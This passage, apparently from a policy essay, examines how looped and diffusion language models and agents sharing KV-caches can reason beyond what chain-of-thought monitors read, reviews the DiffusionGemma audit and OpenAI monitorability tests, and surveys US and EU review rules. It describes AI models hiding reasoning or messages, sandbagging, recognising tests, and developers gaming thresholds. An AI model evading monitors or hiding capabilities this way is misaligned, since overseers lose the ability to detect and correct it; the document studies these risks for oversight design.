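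The forum user MBaert points out a side effect in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (2026). Suppose a model runs ten loops per token and has five slots. On the sixth loop, it overwrites what it stored on the first. The next token's first loop reads that sixth-loop result, and the model works on it for five more loops before storing a new result for the token after that. The hidden chain of computation grows by about five loops with every token, although no token gets more than ten, and the visible text could be filler. Sheffield and colleagues agree that in this design depth grows in proportion to the length of the text.

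A limit on loops per token therefore does not always limit depth, and a developer should calculate depth over a whole answer. Pachocki did not specify which he meant in his statement about Astra. No public evidence shows that Astra shares its cache in this way, and someone replying to MBaert argued that OpenAI's statements would border on lies if it did.

### When agents share internal states

Depth is a poorer guide for groups of models. If several agents run on the same model, one agent's cache can be loaded directly into another's layers. *KVMARK* (2026) notes that this requires no extra training or change to the architecture, and that in earlier experiments it was more accurate than exchanging text, as measured by tests of mathematics, common sense and coding. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the agents also reason in internal states, so each one can finish its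 part of the work and pass it on without producing any text.

Most safety checks for groups of agents cover what the agents write and which tools they use. *LCGuard* (2026) points out that these checks do not restrict what agents pass through a shared cache. It proposes altering each cache before the hand-over so that the receiving agent cannot recover the sender's private information. That could protect privacy, but it would not let an overseer read the rest of the cache.

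If two agents write out their reasoning as usual, but the first gives the second its cache instead of a written summary, an overseer can no longer read the message between them. Yet depth barely changes, because information in the cache still moves only upward through the layers, so the longest unreadable path is still about one trip through the stack. Redwood Research acknowledges this gap in the measure in its proposal.

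Depth does increase if the agents also reason in internal states, because a chain of hidden steps can then continue from one agent to the next. But depth measures only the length of that chain, not the number of agents contributing to it. If a group of deeply recurrent agents began exchanging internal states instead of text, depth might hardly change, even though the group would now work as a single system that nobody could read.

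Sheffield and colleagues suggest a second measure, the total computation in any group of models that interact without readable text. Connecting a hundred agents through their caches would raise this total roughly a hundredfold. But it also rises whenever a developer builds a larger model, so it is useful only for spotting very large jumps.

Asking the developer directly is probably more reliable. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose whether their agents communicate in internal states, keep shared memories in that form, or receive parts of each other's caches. A review could start the first time a company answers yes to any of these. Because the software around the model can connect agents in these ways, this trigger would have to apply to changes in deployment as well as to new models.

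### Compute, capability and unwritten reasoning

US orders and bills have used training compute as a threshold. A developer can estimate it before training, and an outsider can roughly check it against the developer's hardware. It also partly accounts for looping, because each loop adds computation during training. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters but used about as much computation in pretraining as an ordinary model with 32 billion, which a threshold based on parameters would have missed.

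Compute is still a bad guide to whether a design hides more reasoning. If depth grows as the eighth root of compute, a developer would need 256 times as much compute to double a model's depth by ordinary scaling. Running the layers twice also doubles the depth, with only about twice the computation per token. A training-compute threshold would therefore catch many large models with ordinary designs and miss smaller ones with very unusual designs. A developer could stay under the threshold by training with few loops and raising the number at deployment, or by converting an existing model to a looped one and counting only the extra training. Sharing caches between agents requires no training, so the threshold wouldn't catch it.

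Measured capability is closer than architecture to what makes a model dangerous. A jump in capability prompted Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview. But a developer may adopt a new architecture to get the same results more cheaply. The new model could score exactly as well as the old one while writing down much less of its reasoning, and a capability threshold would not trigger a review. Developers also have to wait until after the main training run to measure capability.

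A developer could stay just below a capability threshold without much difficulty, either by dividing one large improvement into several small releases or by making little effort to get the best performance out of the model during the test. If the model's number of loops is adjustable, that setting alone could determine the test result, as Huginn's scores at one loop and at 32 suggest. Examiners would have to test at the highest setting the developer might use.

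The remaining criterion is a disproportionate rise in what a model can do without written reasoning. Redwood Research proposes measuring this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A company would estimate how much a design change raises the model's overall score and its score when it answers immediately, then compare these increases with how the two scores have moved together in the past. If the immediate-answer score rose unusually far relative to the overall score, the new design would probably be allowing more hidden reasoning.

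This would catch things that a depth calculation can miss, including undisclosed cache sharing within a model and training that makes better use of existing depth. Astra is the obvious test case. Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* found that Claude Opus 4.5, answering immediately, solved half of the mathematics problems that would take a person about 3.5 minutes, and that this figure had been doubling every nine months. Opus 4.5 also estimated the human times. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, on a broader set of tasks. The same researchers' median forecast, from data up to April 2026, had been that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

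MBaert's informal experiment supports the same conclusion. MBaert gave models long chains of arithmetic to solve without written reasoning. Astra could handle chains about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. MBaert then found that Astra sometimes used shortcuts and changed the tasks to prevent them, which reduced its lead over the other models to about three times.

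If OpenAI's statement about depth is accurate, a trigger set at twice GPT-4's depth would not have sent Astra to review, but a test of unwritten reasoning might well have. That is a good argument for using both. It is less clear that Astra's unwritten reasoning rose disproportionately, because Astra also improved greatly with written reasoning, and neither test compared the two improvements. A relative limit could miss a large rise in unwritten reasoning if overall capability rose just as fast. Adding an absolute limit would deal with this.

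The results also depend on how hard the examiners try to draw out a model's abilities. A model may not try when asked for an immediate answer, or it may hide what it can do. Fine-tuning it on similar problems would help with both, but too much could teach it new abilities. Sheffield and colleagues see no standard way to settle this, so a developer could choose a method that keeps its model's score low. Test sets also become less useful as models approach the maximum score, and Astra has nearly reached it on the test set that produced the 15-to-40-minute estimate. Testing one model alone also doesn't measure what several agents can do through a shared cache.

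Developers could get around a depth trigger too. One could raise depth by slightly less than the threshold in each new model, so every model should be compared with a fixed reference model rather than the previous release. Another could build a very deep model for internal use and train a shallower one to imitate it. The shallower model would stay below the threshold, but it might have picked up skills it could not have learned alone, such as hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Sheffield and colleagues want companies to disclose when they train models this way.

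Of these triggers, depth is the best to apply before training, together with the direct questions about shared internal states. Once the model exists, the test of unwritten reasoning can catch what the depth calculation missed. Compute and capability are more useful for deciding which models the rule should cover, since a model like Huginn doesn't need a review period. Redwood Research limits its proposal to general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier.

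## What a review can find out

Once a review is triggered, the examiners have to decide what to measure. The fullest published example is Google DeepMind's audit of its text diffusion model, DiffusionGemma. Engels and colleagues divided transparency into two parts. Variable transparency is whether people can understand snapshots of the model's state while it works. Algorithmic transparency is whether people can use those snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its answer. People might understand every snapshot but not how one led to the next. The researchers also measured monitorability directly.

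Google published the model's weights on 10 June 2026, the day *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) announced the model, and the audit appeared later that month. The audit is a good guide to what examiners can measure, but because it came after the release, it doesn't show what the company would have done with a bad result.

### From random tokens to a finished block

DiffusionGemma turns blocks of 256 random tokens into text. On each pass, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary of about 262,000, at every position in the block. A sampling procedure draws a token for each position, keeps the draws where the network's predictions are most certain, and replaces the others with new random tokens. It chooses again on every pass, so it can replace a token that it kept earlier.

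According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the loop stops when the network's predictions for the whole block are almost certain and the most likely tokens are the same as on the previous pass. The prompt and the finished block then serve as context for the next block.

The draft holds only one token per position, so passing on the draft alone would throw away most of what the network had computed. The model therefore also passes on a "self-conditioning" vector for each position. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, called an embedding, and the self-conditioning vector is an average of these embeddings, weighted by the probabilities from the latest pass:

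s = Σ p(v) · e(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v at that position and e(v) is its embedding. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, the vector is a 60:40 blend of their embeddings. On the next pass, a small extra network processes the blend, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the draft token.

Nobody can read such a blend directly, but it consists of word vectors, so it may be possible to translate it back into words. Each new block starts with its vectors set to zero and has access only to the finished text, so unreadable information can build up within a block of 256 tokens but cannot pass to the next one.

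### How much hidden computation is possible

Engels and colleagues compared DiffusionGemma with the Gemma 4 model that Google made it from. They calculated upper bounds on each model's opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation that bypasses readable states, for texts of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Upper bound on depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) | 21,235 | 1 |
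| DiffusionGemma, if the states between passes are unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, if those states are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |

The longest hidden path is one pass if people can read the states, and 48 passes, the maximum, if they can't.

The figure of 28.6 is rough. It assumes the maximum number of passes, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16. Engels and colleagues estimate that its usual depth may be about a third of the bound, which would still be nearly ten times Gemma 4's. The program they used also counts a sorting operation that sends tokens to the right experts, which adds steps but no reasoning. Their formula excludes sorting and gives a ratio close to the number of passes, or about 48 in the worst case. These depth estimates matter little if the model's states turn out to be readable, so the researchers spent much of the audit testing whether they are.

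### Testing whether the vectors are readable

If DiffusionGemma were hiding a complicated message in its vectors, the message would probably be in the exact pattern of many small probabilities. Engels and colleagues therefore removed that pattern. At every position and on every pass, they kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. The altered model scored as well as the original on coding tasks, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, whether they kept the top 8 tokens at each position or every token with a probability above 0.03.

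Stricter filters lowered the scores. A follow-up study repeated the experiment and attributed the drop to the filtered model often getting stuck repeating one token and never reaching an answer, rather than to a need for the unlikely tokens. The researchers largely prevented this by doubling the limit to 96 passes and making the sampling procedure more conservative. The model then kept most of its performance with only the most likely token in each vector.

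Passing on a few tokens helps an overseer only if those tokens mean something. To check this, Engels and colleagues collected DiffusionGemma's responses to 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and compared the tokens that passed each filter with the finished text. They counted a token as explained if it matched, or was close in meaning to, a token within ten positions of it in the finished text.

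With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85% of the tokens were explained even on the first passes. The top-8 filter did much worse, especially on late passes, when the model was often nearly certain of one token, so the other seven were close to noise. The researchers could not rule out that this noise conveyed something, so the reassuring depth of 23,571 depends mainly on the 0.03-threshold test.

Benchmark scores also can't reveal information that the model carries for a purpose the benchmarks don't measure. A developer could reduce this risk by leaving the filter on in deployment, since it didn't measurably reduce performance, although the exact proportions of the remaining blend could still hold some information. Engels and colleagues concede that their argument "is not airtight", because someone could label a translated vector as interpretable when the reasoning behind it was deceptive.

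In the follow-up study, the researchers also looked for tasks in which the model computes with its less likely candidates, and found two. In one, they asked DiffusionGemma to write any letter from A to W and then the letter three places later. It normally wrote G and J. Partway through, they raised the probability of H in the first position but kept G the most likely. One pass later, the second letter changed from J to K. When they raised the probabilities of several letters at once, those of the matching answers all rose together more often than chance would explain. The model could evidently work on several possibilities in parallel, though the researchers found no such effect for multiplication or absolute values.

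The researchers had to interfere with the model in the letter task, but the other example arose on its own. When asked for a palindrome made of whole words, DiffusionGemma began with "All leaves fall when leaves fall all" and switched after a few passes to "All for one and one for all". The second phrase had been gaining probability while the first still ranked higher, and removing that probability could prevent the switch.

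In both cases, a person looking at the probabilities could see which words were competing. The exceptions are therefore evidence that the vectors do something, but not that they carry reasoning people cannot read. An overseer who sees only the top token on each pass will still sometimes miss part of the explanation.

### Reasoning out of order

Readable snapshots establish only variable transparency. They don't show which parts of a block influenced which others, because DiffusionGemma can revise any token based on any other. Engels and colleagues used a series of case studies to find out how the model makes these revisions in practice.

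Some of the findings are harmless. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, the model predicted with near certainty after one pass that its answer would end by position 55, though it had not yet settled what to write. The finished answer had 50 tokens. When the model writes code, it often settles the central logic before the variable names and comments that come earlier in the code.

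Other cases could mislead someone who reads only the finished text. The researchers asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told it to state its answer before its reasoning. It first settled on 9, filled in the reasoning below, and then changed the answer to 8. Before that, it had briefly held two versions of the sentence at once, one with a single-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer. The researchers found this double drafting somewhat concerning because a model might use it to weigh different plans, but they saw DiffusionGemma use it only to work out spacing.

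The clearest gap between DiffusionGemma's reasoning and its finished text appeared when it generated a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones. It had to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs, it wrote the 3, used it to calculate the following terms, and then replaced it, so a digit necessary for the calculation never appeared in the output. An ordinary model's chain of thought would normally show such a step.

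Case studies can't show how common these behaviours are, which the researchers list as an open problem. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, measured one aspect of this by recording the order in which the model first accepted each token in 600 responses. The correlation between that order and the tokens' positions would be 1 if the model worked strictly from left to right and 0 if position made no difference. It was between 0.43 and 0.60 for mathematics, code, factual questions and open-ended requests, and close to 0 for structured data. In 380 of the responses, the model withdrew at least one token it had already accepted.

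DiffusionGemma still has a moderate tendency to accept tokens from left to right, which it may well have inherited from Gemma 4. But this measurement of order is coarse because the model often accepts a dozen or more tokens at once, and it may not reason in the order it accepts them.

The follow-up study addressed that question more directly by replacing part of the model's written reasoning with random tokens and checking whether the answer changed. On easy problems, the answer tended to stay the same and had usually settled before the reasoning did, which suggests that the model filled in an explanation afterwards. On harder problems, the answer tended to depend on the reasoning and settle after it. This fits evidence from ordinary models that written reasoning is more faithful when a task is difficult.

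Google's technical report gives more assurance about transparency than the studies it cites support. It cites Engels and colleagues and Asaria and colleagues for the claim that the vectors map onto readable tokens, "preserving the model's algorithmic transparency". Readable tokens are evidence of variable transparency, but Engels and colleagues consider algorithmic transparency harder to achieve in diffusion models. Asaria and colleagues studied the order in which the model accepts tokens, whether its confidence predicts correct answers, and how its accuracy compares with Gemma 4's.

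An overseer could recover much of the lost information by reading the intermediate drafts as well as the finished text. Engels and colleagues have not built a monitor that does this in real use, and they expect it to take a lot of compute because it would have to read the likely tokens from every pass.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Examiners can also test whether a monitor can identify what a model is doing, without studying how the model works. In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 evaluations for this, of three types, in 24 environments. Engels and colleagues used the part that is openly available.

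In an intervention test, the examiners change something in the prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They might add a hint to a multiple-choice question, and if the hint changes the model's answer, the monitor should be able to find evidence of the hint's influence in the model's reasoning. A process test uses problems that have only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the one the model took. An outcome-property test uses a fact about the result that the examiners can check independently. For example, if the model's program passes all the tests for an impossible coding task, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find signs of that.

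The score, G-mean², runs from 0 to 1. It is usually the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

Most of the frontier reasoning models OpenAI tested were fairly monitorable, but the results varied by subject. Monitors did very badly on ethical dilemmas designed to show whether a model was siding with the user to please them. An average over all tests would hide that weakness, so a review should report each kind of behaviour separately.

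Models became easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Examiners who test a model only at its highest reasoning setting could therefore overestimate how easy it is to monitor the version that most customers use. OpenAI also made models easier to monitor after short reasoning by asking them afterwards whether they had used the hint or done anything "sketchy". This helped most when the monitor could read the model's reasoning about the follow-up question, rather than only its answer.

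Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers, did less damage to monitorability than researchers had feared. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its large training runs and found that it rose in the early steps, then changed little. Two runs by one company are limited evidence, and OpenAI warns that much larger runs could still reduce monitorability.

Model size mattered more. OpenAI trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, making them deeper and wider as compute increased. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, though it took more compute to run. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one did not fit the trend.

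This experiment is useful for reviewing a new architecture because a larger model, like a looped one, can do more computation between tokens. It also suggests that reviewers can compare an old design with a new one fairly by adjusting their reasoning settings until they perform equally well and then comparing their monitorability.

### How DiffusionGemma compared with Gemma 4

Engels and colleagues could not make that adjustment, because developers cannot control how long DiffusionGemma or Gemma 4 reasons. They tested both models on 12 of OpenAI's datasets and found them similarly monitorable.

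But only six of the twelve datasets produced a usable comparison. On five of the others, at least one of the models hardly responded to the change in the prompt, so there was nothing for a monitor to detect. On the sixth, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. Of the usable datasets, three were tests with hints, one tested whether the model would agree with a user's mistaken moral judgement, and two tested whether its reasoning mentioned the theorems a problem required. The discarded datasets included the only one about deliberately failing a test of dangerous knowledge and the only one about lying about an unfinished task. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that DiffusionGemma's reasoning stays informative on ordinary problems, but it provides almost no evidence about deception.

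DiffusionGemma also wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 on every test. Shorter reasoning is generally harder to monitor, so this probably lowered its result. The brevity came from reinforcement learning, which made the model's outputs nearly half as long as before, according to the technical report.

The number of blocks an answer fills matters more for later models. On the technical report's benchmarks, DiffusionGemma wrote about 4,000 tokens per answer, which would fill around 16 blocks. It writes the blocks in order and passes only text from one to the next, like any other model. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that monitorability could be much worse within a single block, but did not test this. A future model with blocks of several thousand tokens might solve a hard problem entirely within one block.

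### Why the results may not carry over

Engels and colleagues warn with good reason that later models might differ. Google made DiffusionGemma by converting a finished ordinary model, Gemma 4, using less than 10% as many training tokens as that model had needed, so it had relatively little training in which to diverge from Gemma 4. Its vectors are also blends of word embeddings by design. A diffusion model trained from scratch, or one given much more reinforcement learning on final answers, might carry information between passes in a less readable form.

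The methods should carry over better than the results. Examiners can calculate depth for any design whose code they can see and run monitorability tests on any model that writes some reasoning. The filter experiment is harder to transfer because it needs vectors that correspond to words. A looped model passes on raw internal states, which may not correspond to words.

Some existing tools may help. Probes are simple detectors that researchers train to recognise a concept in a model's internal states. In the follow-up study, probes trained on Gemma 4 still worked well on DiffusionGemma without retraining, across 56 concepts. That is encouraging for models converted from ordinary ones, but it is little evidence about a design trained from scratch.

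### What tests before deployment cannot settle

A model may behave better in a test than in real use because it recognises the test. OpenAI lists this among the limitations of its evaluations. Examiners can sometimes see in an ordinary model's written reasoning that it has recognised a test. A model whose new architecture moves more of its reasoning into internal states might recognise a test without writing about it, which could make it harder for examiners to check their results. Tests built from real requests, like those Anthropic replayed in its 24-hour review, are harder for a model to recognise.

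If a model rarely misbehaves in tests, examiners have few cases with which to measure whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour, as happened with DiffusionGemma. They can still use harmless tasks, but OpenAI considers it an open question how well those predict real failures. Examiners can also look for more cases through adversarial testing, deliberately trying to make the model misbehave or evade its monitor, but if they fail, a better attempt might still succeed.

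An operator can also change the model's settings after the review. Any user can adjust the limit on DiffusionGemma's passes, and raising it from 48 to 96 would roughly double the worst-case depth if the states were unreadable. It is somewhat reassuring that the follow-up study's filter experiment worked at 96 passes, and that users have little reason to exceed 48, since the technical report found that performance improved little beyond that. But before reinforcement learning, the same model had kept improving up to 192 passes, so further training could make a high limit worthwhile again.

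People outside the developer may do that training. Google released DiffusionGemma with a toolkit for adapting it, and the technical report gives Sudoku as an example. The released model solved none of the puzzles. After the team trained a small add-on, it solved 84.4% and needed about 11 passes instead of 41. A user can do this kind of training on two data-centre chips. The audit of the original weights can't establish whether the adapted model still carries readable guesses from one pass to the next.

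Further training can raise or lower a model's monitorability. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) note that a developer can damage it by compressing the model's reasoning or by training the model against a monitor. They also devised a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This stage restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three test models with degraded reasoning, and it made unsafe behaviour easier to predict in models that had not been degraded.

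A developer whose model did badly in a review might therefore be able to repair it without giving up the architecture. However, Anwar and colleagues were repairing degraded written reasoning, which is a different problem from a design that needs less writing. The developer would also have to repeat the review after the repair and after any other substantial training. Some parts of the review would take little computing time. Asaria and colleagues needed less than an hour on one high-end chip to measure the order in which DiffusionGemma accepts its tokens.

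## How long a review lasts and who decides

Examiners can calculate a new model's depth in seconds but may need weeks to find out whether a monitor can follow its reasoning. They can learn more when they have the model for longer, but the effect of their findings depends on who can act on them. The United States and the European Union have set timing rules for frontier models, and members of Congress have proposed stricter ones. A new architecture does not by itself trigger a review under any of these rules, although the European rules take architecture into account.

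### Thirty voluntary days in the United States

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets the US rule for models that are unusually good at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, uses classified tests to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer can choose those partners together.

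The government can expect at most thirty days of early access. A developer could offer three days or none, because early access is voluntary, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order sets no penalty for releasing a model before the government has finished examining it or against its advice. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval.

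The 30 days come before release to partners, which may be long before the public gets the model, but too late to cover internal use. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before partners got it, so under this order the government's 30 days would have begun at least 12 days after internal use did.

Earlier drafts of the order were stricter. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026), one early draft would have made the review mandatory, and the draft that Trump declined to sign in May had a 90-day window. Ben Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House postponed that signing after inviting leading AI executives. Trump said he didn't want the government to slow innovation.

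Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works at the lobbying firm BGR, called the shorter window a minor win for the technology industry. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he added that the industry still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory. That fear was reasonable, because Congress could make the window compulsory without designing a new system. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order, though voluntary in form, creates classified benchmarks and a review window managed by the government.

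### A threshold that outsiders can't see

The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details with developers. The agencies met the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Ana Maria Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). An official told CBS News only that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry partners, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026).

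The framework was still unpublished in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". Astra is the model at the centre of the argument about recurrent depth, but outsiders don't know how long the government's review of it took or what the examiners found. If the examiners kept to the subject of the order, they tested Astra's hacking abilities and may not have examined how its design affected monitoring.

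A developer that knew the test questions could train its model on them, and the tests could help attackers, so there are good reasons to keep them secret. But the government could do that and still publish how many days a review usually takes, which agencies take part and how a developer can dispute a result. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to publish the framework.

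Secrecy also gives an advantage to the companies that have seen the rules. Alina Maria Stan argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that these are mostly large companies, and she reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A developer that knows what the government will test can prepare during training, while a competitor may find out only after its model is finished and investors are waiting. Publishing the procedure would remove much of this advantage, although a large company would still find it easier to pay for the work.

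A trigger based on architecture would need less secrecy than one based on a test of hacking ability. Developers have to calculate a model's depth themselves before training, so the method and the limit would have to be public. Publishing them wouldn't let a developer cheat by memorising answers, as publishing a hacking test might. A developer could still design a model to stay just under the limit, but if the limit is sensible, encouraging such designs is partly the purpose of the rule.

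Another objection to the order concerns favouritism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government could use its role in choosing early partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware notes that shortly before Mythos Preview came out, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. The label didn't come from the review system, but it makes it easy to imagine officials finding reasons to delay one company's model and not another's. A voluntary system limits this danger because a developer can refuse a review, but that protection disappears if refusing would mean losing its government contracts.

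In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the administration to screen frontier models for hacking and weapons capabilities and to withhold government contracts from companies whose models failed, as CNA reported in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026). The proposal would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. The group wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that already tests some models by agreement with their developers, to lead on the requirements. Withholding contracts would put real pressure on a large company, but much less on one that sells mainly to consumers.

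### A mandatory review that can run out of time

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objected to the White House's AI executive order because it was voluntary. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he accepted that good actors had worked with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, but he didn't trust every developer to do the same. He announced the American AI Security Act in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican.

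According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the bill would have the Commerce Department write regulations for "covered foundation models". Developers would have to give the NSA access to such a model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to hand over information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

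The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend that once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* (2026). The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. But if the government didn't finish the review in time, the developer could deploy the model without it.

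Most frontier models with a new architecture would go through this bill's review simply because they are new models, but the examiners would detect a loss of monitorability only if someone added it to the list of things to examine. Without that addition, the NSA would have no reason to recommend anything if a new looped model wrote down less of its reasoning but was no better at hacking or biology than its predecessor.

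The provision on substantial modifications could be more useful. The regulations could count a large increase in a model's loops, or a switch to agents that exchange internal states, as a substantial modification. They would also have to exclude routine updates, because a developer that changes its model every few weeks could otherwise spend most of the year waiting. Without a clear line between the two, developers would have an incentive to describe their changes as minor.

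Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. This argument is persuasive for weapons, where examiners may need classified knowledge to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous, but much weaker for monitorability. Google DeepMind's staff used no secret information when they tested whether DiffusionGemma's intermediate states were readable, and the people with most experience of such work are at AI companies, safety organisations and bodies like the UK AI Security Institute. For an architecture review under this bill, the NSA would need to bring in some of those people or leave the monitorability testing to CAISI.

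The bill is unlikely to pass in its present form. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Their prospects might then be better. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and that more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

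Lau and colleagues also describe changes to another bill, the FRONTIER Act, that come a little closer to what an architecture review would need. According to Politico, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was adding rules on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their own successors with little human involvement. Companies would have to disclose such work and let auditors examine it. These requirements would depend on how a company develops its models, regardless of what the models can do. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for models that reason in internal states.

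### What examiners can do in thirty days

The order and the bill both use a 30-day period. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed giving a standards body up to 30 days with a model before its release. Critics say examiners will learn little in such a short time.

Whether thirty days is enough depends on what the review has to find out. It is much longer than the 24 hours Anthropic gave itself for Mythos Preview. In that time, a team that already had working tests could calculate the new model's depth, run a set of monitorability tests on it and its predecessor, and check whether the monitor catches fewer cases than before. If the operator can change the number of loops, the team would have to repeat much of this at several settings, which mostly takes more computing power.

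Other questions would not fit in a one-month review. Examiners might have to invent a way to read a looped model's internal states, and nobody can promise to do that in that time. The UK AI Security Institute did not finish its monitoring tests even for Astra, which still writes a chain of thought.

Examiners could save time by starting work before the review period begins. A developer usually knows the architecture before it begins the main training run, so it could send the examiners a description and a small prototype months ahead. The examiners could then adapt their tools while the large model trained and use the 30 days to run tests. This would be harder for a review triggered by capability, because nobody knows how capable a model will be until it has been trained for some time.

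The review period should also start only when the examiners have what they need. If the 30 days begin when a developer first offers access, the developer could use up two weeks by supplying the wrong version of the model or leaving out the settings. The examiners would then have to choose between an incomplete report and an extension. Under the American AI Security Act, they could extend only once.

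### Who could stop a release

Under the executive order, only the developer has the power to act on a serious problem that an examiner finds. The American AI Security Act would give most of that power to the NSA, and other US proposals would give it to different officials.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). An earlier Senate bill from December 2024, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have created an AI Safety Review Office and banned the deployment of risky models. The legislation database AGORA now lists that bill as defunct.

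Another bill would leave the final decision to a judge. Mehr News Agency, an Iranian outlet drawing on Reuters and Politico, reports that the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model but that no official could suspend one alone. The government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from biological weapons, a cyberattack or a model getting around its developer's controls. Anthropic told Reuters that the bill highlights proposals the company had made earlier in the year.

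Requiring a judge is a good answer to the worry about favouritism, since officials would have to prove their case to someone outside the administration. But they would have to prove an imminent danger, which would make the bill almost useless for an architecture review. A model that hides more of its reasoning isn't an imminent danger in itself, though it makes its developer less able to notice one. Even if examiners proved that monitors miss half of what they used to catch, the government would have no grounds to ask for a halt.

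The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, deals with models that are already running. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow or shut down their models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to do so in an emergency. That power is worth having, but officials can use it only once they know that something is wrong, and they are likely to find out later when a model is harder to monitor.

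The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to the right subject. It would have the Energy Department test models for risks including loss of control and "scheming behavior", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* (2025). An examiner looking for scheming would have good reason to ask whether a model can plan without writing anything down. However, the bill would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a looped model trained with fewer could be exempt.

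Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, wants a stronger authority, modelled on drug control. Drug regulators require the company to show that its product is safe and effective. That standard would block almost every frontier model if applied literally, because present tests can't show that a model is safe. A regulator could set a narrower requirement, such as having the developer of a new architecture show that monitors catch at least as much misbehaviour as they did with its previous model. Examiners can measure this, and it would be fair to expect the company to pay for the testing.

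### A European report with no waiting period

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025.

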